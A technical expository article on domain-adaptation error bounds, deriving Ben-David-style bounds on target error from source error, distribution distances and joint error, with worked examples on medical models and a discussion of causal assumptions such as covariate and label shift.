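# Bounding error on a new distribution by training-distribution error plus a distance, and what the bound says about causal models

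## Training and deployment distributions, shifts and causal predictors

A machine-learning model is trained on data from one setting and then used in another, such as a different hospital, a different country, or the same place a few years later. Its error rate is often higher in the new setting. Since the mid-2000s, learning theorists have proved theorems that put an upper limit on the error in the new setting, given the error in the old one and a measure of how far apart the two settings are. These theorems belong to a field called domain adaptation.

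Vadlamani, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference*, trained an image classifier to detect tumours in lymph-node tissue from three hospitals. Given a small square from a microscope slide, the classifier decided whether its centre contained tumour. Accuracy was 96.8% on the training hospitals' images and 96.6% on held-out images from the same hospitals, but 78.7% and 67.3% at two hospitals that had contributed no training data. The size of such a drop varies considerably between training runs. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), the benchmark that supplies this version of the data, reports accuracy of 93.2% at the training hospitals and 70.3% at a new one, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points between runs at the new hospital.

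That classifier uses a network design from 2016, and pathology now uses foundation models, large networks that developers pretrain on big slide collections and then adapt. Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, compared twelve of them with older convolutional networks. The new models did consistently better but still lost accuracy when the test images differed from the training images, so a hospital cannot assume the problem is solved. This is partly because the models pick up where an image came from. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites an evaluation of ten such models in which the medical centre was predictable with 93–99% accuracy for all but one. In *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), fine-tuning raised an index of cross-centre robustness for every model tested.

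Only labels from the new hospitals revealed the drop. A hospital considering adopting the classifier has plenty of slides but few or no labels, and any labels it has may be a skewed selection. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026), for example, estimates a fixed model's error at three other hospitals, where the outcome is recorded only for patients whose clinician ordered the relevant test. The question is therefore what we can infer about the classifier's error at the new hospital from labelled data at the old ones, unlabelled data at the new one, and assumptions about how the old and new hospitals differ.

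### Errors and gaps

The *source* is the distribution that the training examples come from, and the *target* is the distribution on which people will use the model. Each is a joint distribution over inputs and labels, which gives how often each pair of an input x and a label y occurs. A model h maps an input to a predicted label. A *loss* function scores one prediction against the true label. Classification usually uses 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the average loss is the error rate. The *hypothesis class* H is the set of models the learner chooses from, for instance every setting of the weights of one network.

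Averaging the loss over different data gives different errors:

- *Training error* is the average loss on the finite sample that the learner fitted. In the tumour case it was 3.2%.
- *Source error*, written ε_S(h), is the expected loss on fresh examples from the source. The held-out images put it at about 3.4%.
- *Target error*, ε_T(h), is the expected loss on examples from the target: about 21.3% at one new hospital and 32.7% at the other.

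The *shift gap* is a model's target error minus its source error, ε_T(h) − ε_S(h). Here it is 17.9 percentage points at one hospital and 29.3 at the other. Some papers subtract training error instead. *Alleviating Privacy Attacks via Causal Learning* (Tople, Sharma and Nori, 2020) calls this difference "out-of-distribution generalization error". It equals the shift gap plus the ordinary generalisation gap (source error minus training error). At the worse hospital it would be 29.5 points, of which 0.2 come from the ordinary generalisation gap rather than the shift.

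The size of a gap depends heavily on the loss. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, a meta-analysis, found that the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of intensive care models fell fairly mildly on average when they were tested on data from elsewhere. The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who has the event above a random patient who does not. In one sepsis competition, the AUC also fell only mildly, but on a score that rewarded timely alarms, the predictions at a new hospital were worse than making no predictions at all.

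A model can have a small gap between its source and target errors and still have a large target error. A classifier that flips a coin is wrong half the time in both, so its gap is zero, but it is useless. The problem is harder to notice when both models being compared seem reasonable. Suppose one model has an error of 2% in the source and 12% in the target, while a second has 15% in both. The second has no gap, but the first is still the better one to use in the target. A proof that some kind of model has a smaller gap, or a smaller upper bound on its gap, therefore does not show which model makes fewer mistakes in the target.

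The gap also mixes the effect of the shift with the difficulty of the test data. Koh and colleagues give the example of a model that detects wheat heads in photographs, trained on fields in Europe and tested on fields in North America. Wheat grows more densely in some regions than in others, and dense wheat is harder for any detector, even one trained on those fields. A difference between European and North American accuracy may therefore reflect difficulty rather than the shift. To separate the two, they hold the test data fixed and compare the model trained in Europe with one whose training data included North American fields.

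Oomen, de Wall and colleagues (2025), in *International validation of a pre-transplant risk assessment tool for graft survival*, fitted a model to data on kidney transplants in Dutch children and then applied it abroad. Its ten-year AUC was 0.77 in the Netherlands, 0.63 in Germany and 0.60 in France. When they refitted the same predictors to each country's own data, the AUC rose to 0.73 in Germany and 0.76 in France. German and French patients were therefore not much harder to predict, and most of the fall came from using the Dutch coefficients in the other countries. The Dutch cohort had only 273 transplants, with a fifth of them held out for validation, so the 0.77 is a rough figure.

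The opposite reading is sometimes right. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) scored patients at outside hospitals by their similarity to the development data, and concluded that the gap between internal and external performance largely reflected a different mix of patients rather than a failure of the model. The cause matters for deciding whom to blame or whether retraining would help, but patients at the new hospital face the target error either way.

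### What can shift

Two distributions over inputs and labels can differ in several ways, and what a user may conclude about target error depends on which.

Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes while the distribution of labels given the input, P(Y | X), stays the same. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gives the standard example of a spam filter trained on existing users' mail and then used for a new user. The new user receives different mail, but users generally agree about what counts as spam. Differences in staining and scanning between hospitals are also covariate shift, provided that any given image would get the same label at either hospital. Error can still rise under covariate shift, because the model was fitted to inputs that were common in the source, and the target may consist mostly of inputs for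 which it had few training examples.

Under *label shift*, P(Y) changes while P(X | Y), the appearance of cases with a given label, stays the same. Disease prevalence varies between regions, as the review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* notes, but a given disease may look the same in patients everywhere. Suppose a test catches 90% of sick people and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones. If half of those tested are sick, a person who tests positive has a 90% chance of having the disease. If only one in ten is sick, that chance falls to 50%. Label shift therefore usually changes P(Y | X) as well, and someone who mistakes it for covariate shift will wrongly treat P(Y | X) as fixed.

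The last possibility is a change in the *label mechanism*, the process that produces the label from the inputs and other causes. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of food stamps in the United States, where each state has its own eligibility rules. Two households with the same income and size can therefore differ in eligibility if they live in different states. No amount of unlabelled household data from the second state would reveal this, because the households in both states may look the same.

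Real shifts tend to combine these changes. In the kidney study, the median donor age was 43 in the Dutch cohort and 16 in the French one, living donors supplied 43% of Dutch grafts and 19% of French ones, and the share of grafts lost also differed. Refitting the coefficients helped a lot, which suggests but does not prove that the relation between predictors and outcome differed too.

### Causal graphs and causal models

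Causal graphs are the usual way to reason about why some relations still hold after a move from training to deployment and others do not. A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. The *parents* of the label are its direct causes among the variables in the graph, and its *children* are the variables that it directly causes. Suppose the label is lung disease, and the features are smoking, coughing and a printed mark on the X-ray. Smoking is a parent of the disease and coughing is a child. The mark is neither, but it may still predict the disease very well if the one hospital that prints it treats the sickest patients. MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* describes how a model that relies on such a mark could miss the disease at a hospital that does not use it.

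An *intervention* sets a variable from outside, overriding its usual causes. If doctors hand out an effective cough suppressant, coughing no longer indicates the disease, and a model that relies on coughing will make errors. A tobacco tax that halves smoking changes the number of smokers but not the effect of smoking on a person's lungs. More generally, according to Tople and colleagues, the relation between a label and its parents survives interventions on any of the features, as long as the process that produces the label from its parents stays the same, but the label's relation to its children and to merely correlated features can break.

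From here on, a *causal model* means a predictor that uses only the parents of the label, though elsewhere the phrase often means the causal graph and its equations. An *all-features model*, which Tople and colleagues call associational, may use any of the available features. It doesn't have to use them all, so every causal model is also an all-features model.

The argument for expecting causal relationships to be more stable is that they depend on fewer things staying the same. Smoking leads to lung disease through a single, largely biological mechanism that does not depend on why a person smokes. The correlation between the X-ray mark and the disease depends on a hospital's printing habits, its referral patterns and the local rate of disease, and a change in any of these alters it. It seems reasonable to expect a single mechanism to last longer than a by-product of several, but this is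 an empirical expectation that has to be checked case by case. For example, income is clearly a causal parent of food-stamp eligibility, yet the rule that connects them differs between states.

Restricting a model to parents can also make it less accurate. Symptoms are children of a disease, so the restriction excludes them, and a diagnostic model without symptoms would often be poor. Tople and colleagues accept that some tasks need symptoms, but warn that including them means assuming that nobody will ever intervene on them and that all their causes are observed.

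Shifts are harder to handle when there is a *hidden confounder*, an unobserved variable that influences both the features and the label. For example, local air pollution might drive away health-conscious people and also damage lungs. Reddy and colleagues simulated a case where the average level of the confounder differed between environments. The label rose with the observed feature within each environment, but a regression on the pooled data gave the opposite trend. Adding a feature that carried information about the confounder improved predictions in new environments, even though that feature did not cause the label. When the confounder's distribution shifts, P(X), P(Y), P(X | Y) and P(Y | X) can all change at once, and the only relation that stays the same involves the unmeasured confounder. A causal model in the sense above then loses its guarantee, and the features it discards may be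 useful.

### The bound in words

The best-known theorem of the family, due to Ben-David and colleagues, bounds a model's target error by the sum of three terms. The first is the model's source error. The second is a distance between the source and target input distributions. This distance depends on the hypothesis class because it grows with the largest change, from source to target, in how often two models in the class disagree. The third is the *joint error*, λ, the smallest sum of source and target error that any single model in the class attains.

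The user can estimate the first part from labelled source data and the second from unlabelled data from both distributions. Estimating the joint error requires target labels, which the user lacks, so people generally assume that it is small. That assumption may be wrong. In the kidney study, one model fitted to all the countries together reached a ten-year AUC of only 0.61, which hints that no single set of coefficients suited them all. (The theorem does not apply directly to AUC, which compares pairs of patients.) The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains why a better theorem could not remove the assumption. Where the source carries no information about the target's labels, two target problems can give the learner the same data but have different labels, so no learner can guarantee low error on both.

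People who design training methods use the theorem most. *Trust-Aware Joint Feature-Prediction Discrepancy for Robust Domain Adaptation* (2026) starts from a model already trained on the source and justifies its adaptation step on the grounds that it shrinks the distance. *Joint Distribution Alignment for Universal Domain Adaptation* (2026) derives its own upper bound and trains by minimising it. *Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains* (2026) calls the original bound influential but objects that it concentrates on the inputs, so a classifier can fail in the target even when the distance is small. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) objects that the distance can be as large as possible in cases where transfer is intuitively easy.

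Tople and colleagues use a bound on target error minus training error to argue that causal models leak less information about their training data. They consider membership inference attacks, in which an outsider tries to learn whether a particular person's record was in the training data by exploiting differences in how the model behaves on seen and unseen records. In their experiments, these attacks succeeded up to 80% of the time on models using all features when the test distribution changed, but did little better than guessing on causal models. The gap between the two errors is what matters for privacy, but a hospital choosing a tumour classifier needs to know the target error, and the same bound may be much less useful for that.

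## Deriving the bound and choosing a distance

The three-part bound is Theorem 2 of Ben-David and colleagues. Their Theorem 1 is cruder, but proving it first is good preparation, and its faults explain why Theorem 2 needs an unusual distance.

### Theorem 1 and its two faults

Let f_S(x) be the probability that input x has label 1 in the source, and f_T(x) the same probability in the target. Write ε_S(h, g) for the average of |h(x) − g(x)| over source inputs. If h and g are both classifiers, this is the share of source inputs on which they disagree. If g is f_S, it is the source error ε_S(h). Theorem 1 holds for any model h:

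ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + d₁(S, T) + min{ E_S|f_S − f_T|, E_T|f_S − f_T| }

Here d₁(S, T) = 2 sup_B |P_S(B) − P_T(B)|, where B ranges over all measurable sets of inputs. This is twice the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set.

The proof starts from the source error of h and replaces the source labels with target labels, keeping the source inputs. This raises the error by at most E_S|f_S − f_T|. It then replaces the source inputs with target inputs, keeping the target labels. Since |h − f_T| is at most 1, this raises the error by at most d₁, the integral of |p_S − p_T|, where p_S and p_T are the input densities. Making the two changes in the opposite order gives E_T|f_S − f_T| instead of E_S|f_S − f_T|, so the bound can use the smaller of the two. The d₁ term is twice as large as necessary, because |h − f_T| lies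 between 0 and 1 and its average can therefore change by at most half of d₁.

The first fault is that nobody can estimate d₁ accurately from finite samples without assumptions about the distributions. Suppose the source and target are the same continuous distribution, and we draw 1,000 inputs from each. The two samples will share no values, so the set B of the 1,000 target values has frequency 1 in the target sample and 0 in the source sample. The estimated distance is therefore as large as possible, although the true distance is zero.

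The second fault is that d₁ counts differences that no model in the class could exploit. If two scanners produce identical images except that the last digit of each pixel is always even on one and always odd on the other, d₁ takes its maximum value of 2. Yet a classifier that rounds the last digit away would have the same error on both.

### Restricting the distance to a hypothesis class

Both faults come from letting B be any set at all. The *H-divergence* allows only the sets that some model in the class H labels as 1:

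d_H(S, T) = 2 sup_{h in H} |P_S(h(x) = 1) − P_T(h(x) = 1)|

It is never larger than d₁, and unlabelled samples suffice to estimate it when H has a finite VC dimension. (The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of points that the models in H can label in every possible way.) But it measures how often a model answers 1, whereas an error is a disagreement between a model and the truth. The *HΔH-divergence* therefore uses the regions where two models disagree:

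d_HΔH(S, T) = 2 sup_{h, h′ in H} |P_S(h(x) ≠ h′(x)) − P_T(h(x) ≠ h′(x))|

Half of this quantity is the *discrepancy distance* for 0–1 loss, written disc(S, T). If two models disagree on 5% of source inputs and 9% of target inputs, and no other pair's disagreement rate changes by more, the discrepancy is 0.04.

The discrepancy can be much smaller than total variation. For example, let the source be uniform on the odd hundredths 0.01, 0.03, …, 0.99, and the target uniform on the even hundredths 0.02, 0.04, …, 1.00. The two distributions have no input in common, so d₁ is 2. Let H contain every rule that predicts 1 above some cut-off and 0 otherwise. Two such rules disagree exactly on the interval between their cut-offs. Odd and even hundredths alternate, so their counts in any interval differ by at most one. Each point has probability 1/50, so the discrepancy is 0.02.

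Let the true label be 1 above 0.51, and let a trained model place its cut-off at 0.60. The model is wrong on four source points (0.53 to 0.59) and five target points (0.52 to 0.60), so its source error is 8% and its target error is 10%. Adding the discrepancy to the source error gives a bound of 10%, which equals the target error. Theorem 1 gives 208%, or 108% without the unnecessary factor of two. Both of these bounds are vacuous, because an error rate can never exceed 100%.

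### Theorem 2, line by line

Let h* be the model in H with the smallest sum of source and target error. That sum is the joint error, λ = ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*). For any h in H:

1. ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h*) + ε_T(h, h*)
2. ≤ ε_T(h*) + ε_S(h, h*) + |ε_T(h, h*) − ε_S(h, h*)|
3. ≤ ε_T(h*) + ε_S(h, h*) + ½ d_HΔH(S, T)
4. ≤ ε_T(h*) + ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*) + ½ d_HΔH(S, T)
5. = ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(S, T) + λ

Line 1 is the triangle inequality. If h is wrong about an input, then either h* is wrong too or the two models disagree. This step makes the bound looser when there are target inputs that h gets right and h* gets wrong. These inputs add nothing to the left side but count twice on the right, once as errors of h* and once as disagreements.

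Line 2 moves the disagreement between h and h* from the target to the source, where the user has labels. This does not loosen the bound if the two models disagree more often in the target. If they disagree less often there, the bound becomes looser because the absolute value adds the difference instead of subtracting it.

Line 3 replaces the change for this one pair with the largest change for any pair in H. This step often loosens the bound the most, because the worst pair may consist of two models that no training procedure would choose. Some version of this step is unavoidable because the user doesn't know h*.

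Line 4 applies the triangle inequality again, this time on the source distribution. Two models can disagree only on inputs where at least one of them is wrong. Inputs where both are wrong count twice on the right-hand side, although the models agree there.

When there is no shift, lines 2 and 3 don't loosen the bound, so its entire excess over the true error comes from lines 1 and 4. That excess is λ, which here is twice the error of h*. If h*, the best model in the class, has an error of 5%, a model with an error of 8% gets a bound of 18% on its own training distribution.

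The published theorem also replaces the divergence by its estimate from unlabelled samples and adds an allowance for sampling error.

### Why the joint error appears

The HΔH-divergence controls disagreements between members of H. The true labelling function is usually not in H, so the proof uses a member of H in its place, and λ accounts for that member's own errors. Theorem 1 needs no such substitute because d₁ covers every set of inputs, including the set where h differs from the true labelling function.

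So λ can be large even if the labels arise in the same way in both distributions. *Domain Adaptation* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2009) illustrates a case where one labelling rule applies everywhere. The target has no inputs in some regions, so a straight line separates its two classes perfectly, but no straight line does so in the source. For linear classifiers, λ is therefore above zero, although this is pure covariate shift. Whether a user may assume that λ is small depends on the class of classifiers as well as on how the labels arise.

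Enlarging the class can lower λ but can also raise the distance. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020) illustrate this in *A survey on domain adaptation theory* with a pair of samples that a nonlinear classifier could separate and a linear one could not, so the divergence differed drastically between the two classes. In the example of the hundredths, suppose we add to H a parity rule that predicts 1 on even hundredths and 0 on odd ones. This rule disagrees with the rule "always 0" on every target input and no source input, so the discrepancy jumps from 0.02 to 1. The trained model is still wrong on 8% of source inputs and 10% of target inputs, but the bound on its target error is now 108%. The same model can therefore have a useful bound in one class and a vacuous one in another. If H contains every possible function, the discrepancy equals the total variation distance, and the bound has the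 same faults as Theorem 1.

Wang and Mao (2024), in *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation*, note that λ can be very pessimistic when the relation between inputs and labels changes. They show that one can replace it with the smaller of two errors: that of the source's labelling function in the target, and that of the target's labelling function in the source. This more closely resembles the last term of Theorem 1, but it still requires knowing the target labels.

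### Other losses

Mansour and colleagues extended the distance from 0–1 loss to a general loss L:

disc_L(S, T) = max_{h, h′ in H} |E_S L(h(x), h′(x)) − E_T L(h(x), h′(x))|

It is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality, but it can be zero for two different distributions, so it isn't strictly a distance. This is useful here because a difference between distributions should not count if no pair of models can be used to detect it.

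Now let ε_S(h, h′) stand for the average of L(h(x), h′(x)) in the source. If L is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality, the first three lines of the proof work for any reference model h′ in H:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h, h′) + disc_L(S, T) + ε_T(h′)

Choosing h′ = h* and applying the triangle inequality in the source gives Theorem 2. Mansour and colleagues use two reference models instead, the best model for the source, h_S*, and the best for the target, h_T*:

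ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h_T*) + ε_S(h, h_S*) + ε_S(h_S*, h_T*) + disc_L(S, T)

The derivation sets h′ = h_T* and splits ε_S(h, h_T*) at h_S*. If training finds the best source model, so that h = h_S*, the term ε_S(h, h_S*) is zero. The target error of h then exceeds that of the best target model in the class by at most the discrepancy plus the disagreement between h_S* and h_T* on the source. A high source error no longer inflates the bound if every model in the class would also do badly on the source.

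Neither bound is always better. In an extreme case where H contains a single model with an error of 10% in both distributions, the discrepancy is zero. The bound of Mansour and colleagues then gives 10%, while Theorem 2 gives 30%, since λ alone is 20%. They note that a factor of three can also arise in more realistic cases, especially when the class is far from the true labelling function. But their bound can be loose when the best model for one distribution differs from the best for the other, even if a third model does well in both. A later version in Mohri's lecture slides *Domain Adaptation* addresses this by taking the minimum over both reference models. All these versions contain terms that require target labels.

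The bound becomes very simple if H contains a single labelling function that is correct in both distributions. Taking that function as the reference model gives

|ε_T(h) − ε_S(h)| ≤ disc_L(S, T)

and the discrepancy limits the shift gap directly, in both directions.

#### Squared error

Regression usually uses squared error, which violates the triangle inequality. For predictions of 0, 1 and 2, the squared difference between the first and last is 4, but the squared differences between consecutive predictions add up to only 2. The proof of Theorem 2 therefore fails at lines 1 and 4.

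One repair is to work with root mean squared error, which does satisfy the triangle inequality. For any reference model h′ in H this gives

√ε_T(h) ≤ √ε_T(h′) + √( ε_S(h, h′) + disc_L(S, T) )

Another is to use the inequality (a + b)² ≤ 2a² + 2b², which keeps the squares but doubles terms each time.

Mansour and colleagues take a different route. They assume that predictions and labels lie between −M and M. Changing a prediction by some amount then changes the squared error by at most 4M times that amount. With this they compare two models from the same algorithm, kernel ridge regression, which penalises complicated functions with a strength β. One model is trained on the source sample and the other on the target sample with its true labels. If the target's labelling function is in the class and agrees with the source labels on the source sample, the squared errors of the two models differ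 at every input by at most

4Mκ √( disc_L / β )

where κ limits the size of the kernel features and disc_L is the discrepancy between the two samples. The guarantee covers the cost of training on the wrong sample, and the target error could still be large if the target-trained model is poor. A large β makes the bound small mainly because it pulls both models towards zero. For labelling functions that differ by a root mean square of δ on the source sample, the bound becomes (2κM/β)(κδ + √(κ²δ² + 4β disc_L)).

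Squared error also makes the discrepancy easy to calculate for linear models. Let H contain the functions w·x with |w| ≤ 1. The difference between two such models is u·x with |u| ≤ 2, so the discrepancy is four times the largest absolute eigenvalue of E_T[xxᵀ] − E_S[xxᵀ]. With one feature whose mean square rises from 1 to 1.5, the discrepancy is 2. A change in distribution that does not alter these second moments has no effect on it. Without the limit on w, the discrepancy would be infinite whenever the second moments differed, because the models' coefficients could be arbitrarily large. *Recovery Guarantees for Continual Learning of Dependent Tasks* (2026) raises this problem for absolute-error regression, in a related distance that compares models with the true labels instead of with one another.

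### Choosing among the other distances

Many of the alternatives measure the largest change in the average of a function g between source and target, but they differ in which functions g they allow. Total variation allows every function with values between 0 and 1, while the discrepancy allows only the losses between two models in H. The table below lists the main options.

| Distance | What it compares | Main assumptions | Main cost |
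|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | Every set of inputs | Similar labelling functions | Maximal without overlap; no general way to estimate it |
| Discrepancy | Disagreements between all pairs of models | Small λ | Grows with the class |
| Density ratio, Rényi divergence | Relative frequency of each input | Overlap and covariate shift | Infinite without overlap; rare inputs can dominate |
| Wasserstein distance | How far probability has to move | Meaningful distances between inputs; smooth models; small λ | Depends on scaling; needs many samples in high dimensions |
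| Kernel mean distance | Averages of kernel features | Losses that the kernel can represent; small λ | Depends on the kernel |
| Discrepancy fixed to one model | Disagreements with that model | Small λ | A new calculation for every model |

#### Density ratios and Rényi divergence

The *density ratio* w(x) = p_T(x)/p_S(x) measures how much more common an input x is in the target than in the source. Under covariate shift and overlap (every input possible in the target is also possible in the source), weighting the error on each source input by w(x) and averaging gives the target error exactly, with no λ and no hypothesis class.

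Suppose that old patients make up 10% of the source and 50% of the target, and that a model is wrong on 10% of old patients and 2% of young ones. Its source error is 2.8%. Weighting old patients by 5 and young ones by 5/9 gives a weighted error of 6%, which is the true target error.

Rare inputs with large weights make the estimate unstable. *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* gives guarantees for unbounded weights, provided that the average of w² over the source distribution is finite. This condition is related to the *Rényi divergence*, a family of measures with a parameter α that depend on powers of the density ratio. *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Renyi Divergence* (2012) uses the exponential of this divergence, which equals the average of w² when α = 2.

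A bound of this type multiplies the source error instead of adding to it. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the target error is at most the square root of the product of E_S[w²] and the source error. In the example, E_S[w²] is about 2.78 and the bound is 28%. Taking α to infinity gives a bound of the largest weight times the source error, here 14%. Both bounds are well above the true 6% because they must hold even if all the errors fall where the weights are large. If the source error is zero, they guarantee that the target error is zero. Theorem 2 guarantees this only if the distance and λ are also zero.

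Without overlap the Rényi divergence is infinite, as it is for the odd and even hundredths. Ben-David and colleagues point out that the HΔH-divergence is large only if the regions where the supports differ coincide with regions where classifiers disagree. But relying on this divergence in place of overlap requires assuming that λ is small, which is then an assumption about labels in a region where the source has no examples.

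#### Wasserstein and kernel mean distances

The *Wasserstein distance* W₁ is the smallest average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. In the hundredths example every point moves by 0.01, so W₁ is 0.01. *Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation* (2017) gives the bound

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + 2K·W₁(S, T) + λ

where K limits how quickly a model's output can change with its input. A hard cut-off jumps from 0 to 1, so no finite K applies. If we replace it by a ramp that rises over a width of 0.1, K is 10 and the distance term is 0.2. The discrepancy of these ramps, with absolute difference as the loss, is still at most 0.02. *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation with Optimal Transport* (2016) argues that Wasserstein bounds are tighter than other state-of-the-art results and easier to compute, but the example shows that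 the first advantage isn't general. The distance also depends on units. Measuring a feature in millimetres instead of metres multiplies its movement by 1,000, and K has to fall by the same factor for the bound to stay the same.

The *kernel mean distance*, usually called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), represents each input by a vector of kernel features and compares the two distributions' average vectors. It takes little computation. With a linear kernel it compares only the means of the inputs, while a Gaussian kernel can detect any difference between distributions. An error bound based on MMD requires the assumption that the relevant losses lie in the kernel's function space and have a limited norm there. A Gaussian kernel's space contains only smooth functions, which excludes the 0–1 disagreement between two hard classifiers.

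#### Distances fixed to one model

Line 3 of the proof uses the largest change over all pairs, but the user already knows h, one member of the relevant pair. Keeping h fixed and searching only over h′ gives a distance that is never larger. In the hundredths example with the parity rule included, the trained model disagrees with the parity rule on 40% of source inputs and 60% of target inputs. The distance with h fixed is therefore 0.2 instead of 1, and the bound falls from 108% to 28%.

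Kuroki and colleagues' source-guided discrepancy, as *Regularized Transport Weights* (2026) describes it, fixes one model to the one with the lowest source error. Wang and Mao allow any h and also remove the absolute value that an earlier definition contained, because it can exaggerate the difference between the two distributions. With a version of their distance based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of how one distribution differs from another, they prove for losses between 0 and 1 that

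ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + √( 2·D_h(T, S) ) + λ

where D_h is never larger than the ordinary Kullback–Leibler divergence. The square root makes small distances expensive: a value of 0.02 adds 20 percentage points.

Localisation reduces the distance further by searching only over models h′ with a low source error. In the example, the parity rule is wrong on 48% of source inputs, so a limit of 10% excludes it and the distance returns to 0.02. The bound still holds if h* meets the limit, which the user has to assume. This is a weaker assumption than λ meeting the limit. *ODD* (2025) builds on a related bound, the disagreement discrepancy, and accounts for the region where source and target overlap.

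A distance that holds h fixed has to be recalculated for each candidate model. This adds little work when judging one model, but an algorithm that changes h at every training step has to solve a new search problem each time.

### Recent changes to the form of the bound

Several papers from 2026 change the terms of the bound. *Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains* rewrites Theorem 2 with joint distributions of inputs and labels, so a change in class frequencies increases the distance. Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, drops both the HΔH-divergence and λ. He bounds how much a classifier's error exceeds that of the best possible classifier for each target, averaged over several targets. Besides sampling terms, the bound contains 2√2 times the average Jensen–Shannon distance between source and target joint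 distributions, plus a similar term for the optimal classifiers' predictions and the labels. The Jensen–Shannon distance is symmetric and ranges from 0 to about 0.83. For error rates, the first of these terms alone exceeds 1 once the average distance is above about 0.35, and it reaches its maximum of about 2.35 in the hundredths example. Zheng says that nothing can be done about these terms without access to the target.

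*A Theory of Random Graph Shift in Truncated-Spectrum vRKHS* (2026) removes λ in another way. It assumes that both distributions share one labelling function, and its bound is the source error plus the product of a Wasserstein distance and a complexity factor. That factor is a norm of the loss between the model and the labelling function. The bound therefore assumes that the labelling function is smooth, rather than that some model in the class fits both distributions.

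Separating the kinds of shift can also help. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) treats each training domain in turn as new, and bounds its error by the sum of the error on the other training domains, a term for changed class frequencies and a term for changed features. The class term multiplies the change in each class's share by the model's error on that class. Suppose the old and young patients in the earlier example were instead ill and healthy. The shares change by 0.4 each, so the term is 0.4 × 10% + 0.4 × 2%, or 4.8 percentage points. Adding this to the source error of 2.8% gives 7.6%, compared with a true error of 6%. A target domain outside the training set needs one more term, for its Wasserstein distance from a mixture of the training domains.

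Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization*, assume covariate shift and treat domains as random draws from a population. Their bound depends on the curvature of the space in which the model represents its inputs, and on how closely the domains resemble their average. They measure this resemblance by 1/√(C − 1), where C is the largest average squared density ratio between any domain and the average domain. Requiring C to be finite brings back a form of overlap, since no domain may then contain inputs that the average domain lacks. They bound the average error over the population of domains. That average may be the right quantity for a hospital network planning to use one model at hundreds of sites, but a single hospital could have a much higher error without contradicting the theorem.

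## Deciding what may be assumed about how labels arise

A user can estimate the source error and the distance without target labels, but cannot determine λ from these two terms. In the example of the odd and even hundredths, both settings had the same labelling rule, so λ was 0, and the trained model's target error was 10%. If every target label were reversed, λ would rise to 0.98 and the model's target error to 90%. The source error would still be 8% and the discrepancy would still be 0.02, because neither depends on the target labels.

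Estimating the labelling term in Theorem 1, the average of |f_S − f_T|, also requires target labels. Any guarantee therefore depends on an assumption about how the target labels arise, and the reasons for it must come largely from knowledge of the problem.

### Four candidate assumptions

*Domain Adaptation by Using Causal Inference to Predict Invariant Conditional Distributions* (Magliacane, van Ommen and colleagues, 2018) represents the change of setting in the causal graph with a variable D, which is 0 in the source and 1 in the target. D has an arrow to everything the change affects directly. The label's distribution given a set of features A is the same in both settings if A *separates* D from the label, meaning that conditioning on A blocks every path between them. Conditioning on a variable blocks a path if the variable is a link in a chain or a common cause of its two neighbours on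 the path, but opens the path if the variable is their common effect.

| Assumption | What stays the same | Effect on the bound | Graph that would justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The label's distribution given all inputs | Removes the labelling term of Theorem 1, but not λ | The inputs together separate D from the label |
| Label shift | The inputs' distribution given the label | Replaces the bound with a direct calculation | The label causes the inputs, and D acts only on the label |
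| Invariant subset | The label's distribution given some features A | Removes the labelling term for models that use only A | A separates D from the label |
| Small λ | One model in the class does well in both settings | Makes λ small by assumption | None on its own |

Whether **covariate shift** holds depends on where the change acts as well as on which way the arrows point. Suppose a model predicts the lung disease from the earlier example using both smoking and coughing. If the settings differ only by a tobacco tax, D points to smoking alone, and covariate shift holds even though coughing is an effect of the disease. If many people in the target also take a cough suppressant, D points to coughing too. Coughing is then a common effect of D and the disease, so conditioning on it opens a path between them. Covariate shift fails because a smoker without a cough is more likely to be ill in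 the target than in the source. It can also fail if a hidden confounder affects both the label and an input that D acts on.

Even where covariate shift holds, it does not restrict the labels of inputs that occur only in the target. Reversing the labels of the even hundredths did not violate it, because the source contains no even hundredths. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, note that when the input space is large, as it usually is with images, the same input is unlikely to appear in both samples, so any pattern of labels is consistent with the assumption. Covariate shift is much more useful when the two distributions overlap and there is enough data, because weighting source errors by the density ratio then recovers the target error.

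**Label shift** is plausible when the label is a disease, the inputs are its symptoms, and the settings differ only in how common the disease is. The user can then calculate the target error without target labels. Suppose a test flags 90% of sick people and 20% of healthy ones. If half the people in the source are sick, the source error is 15%. In the target, the test flags 27% of people. If a share p of them is sick, then 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.27, which gives p = 0.1. The target error is therefore 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 20%, or 19%. Unlabelled data can refute the assumption if the flag rate is below 20% or above 90%, since no mixture of sick and healthy people would produce such a rate. But a rate of 27% doesn't confirm the assumption, because a change in the symptoms could also produce it.

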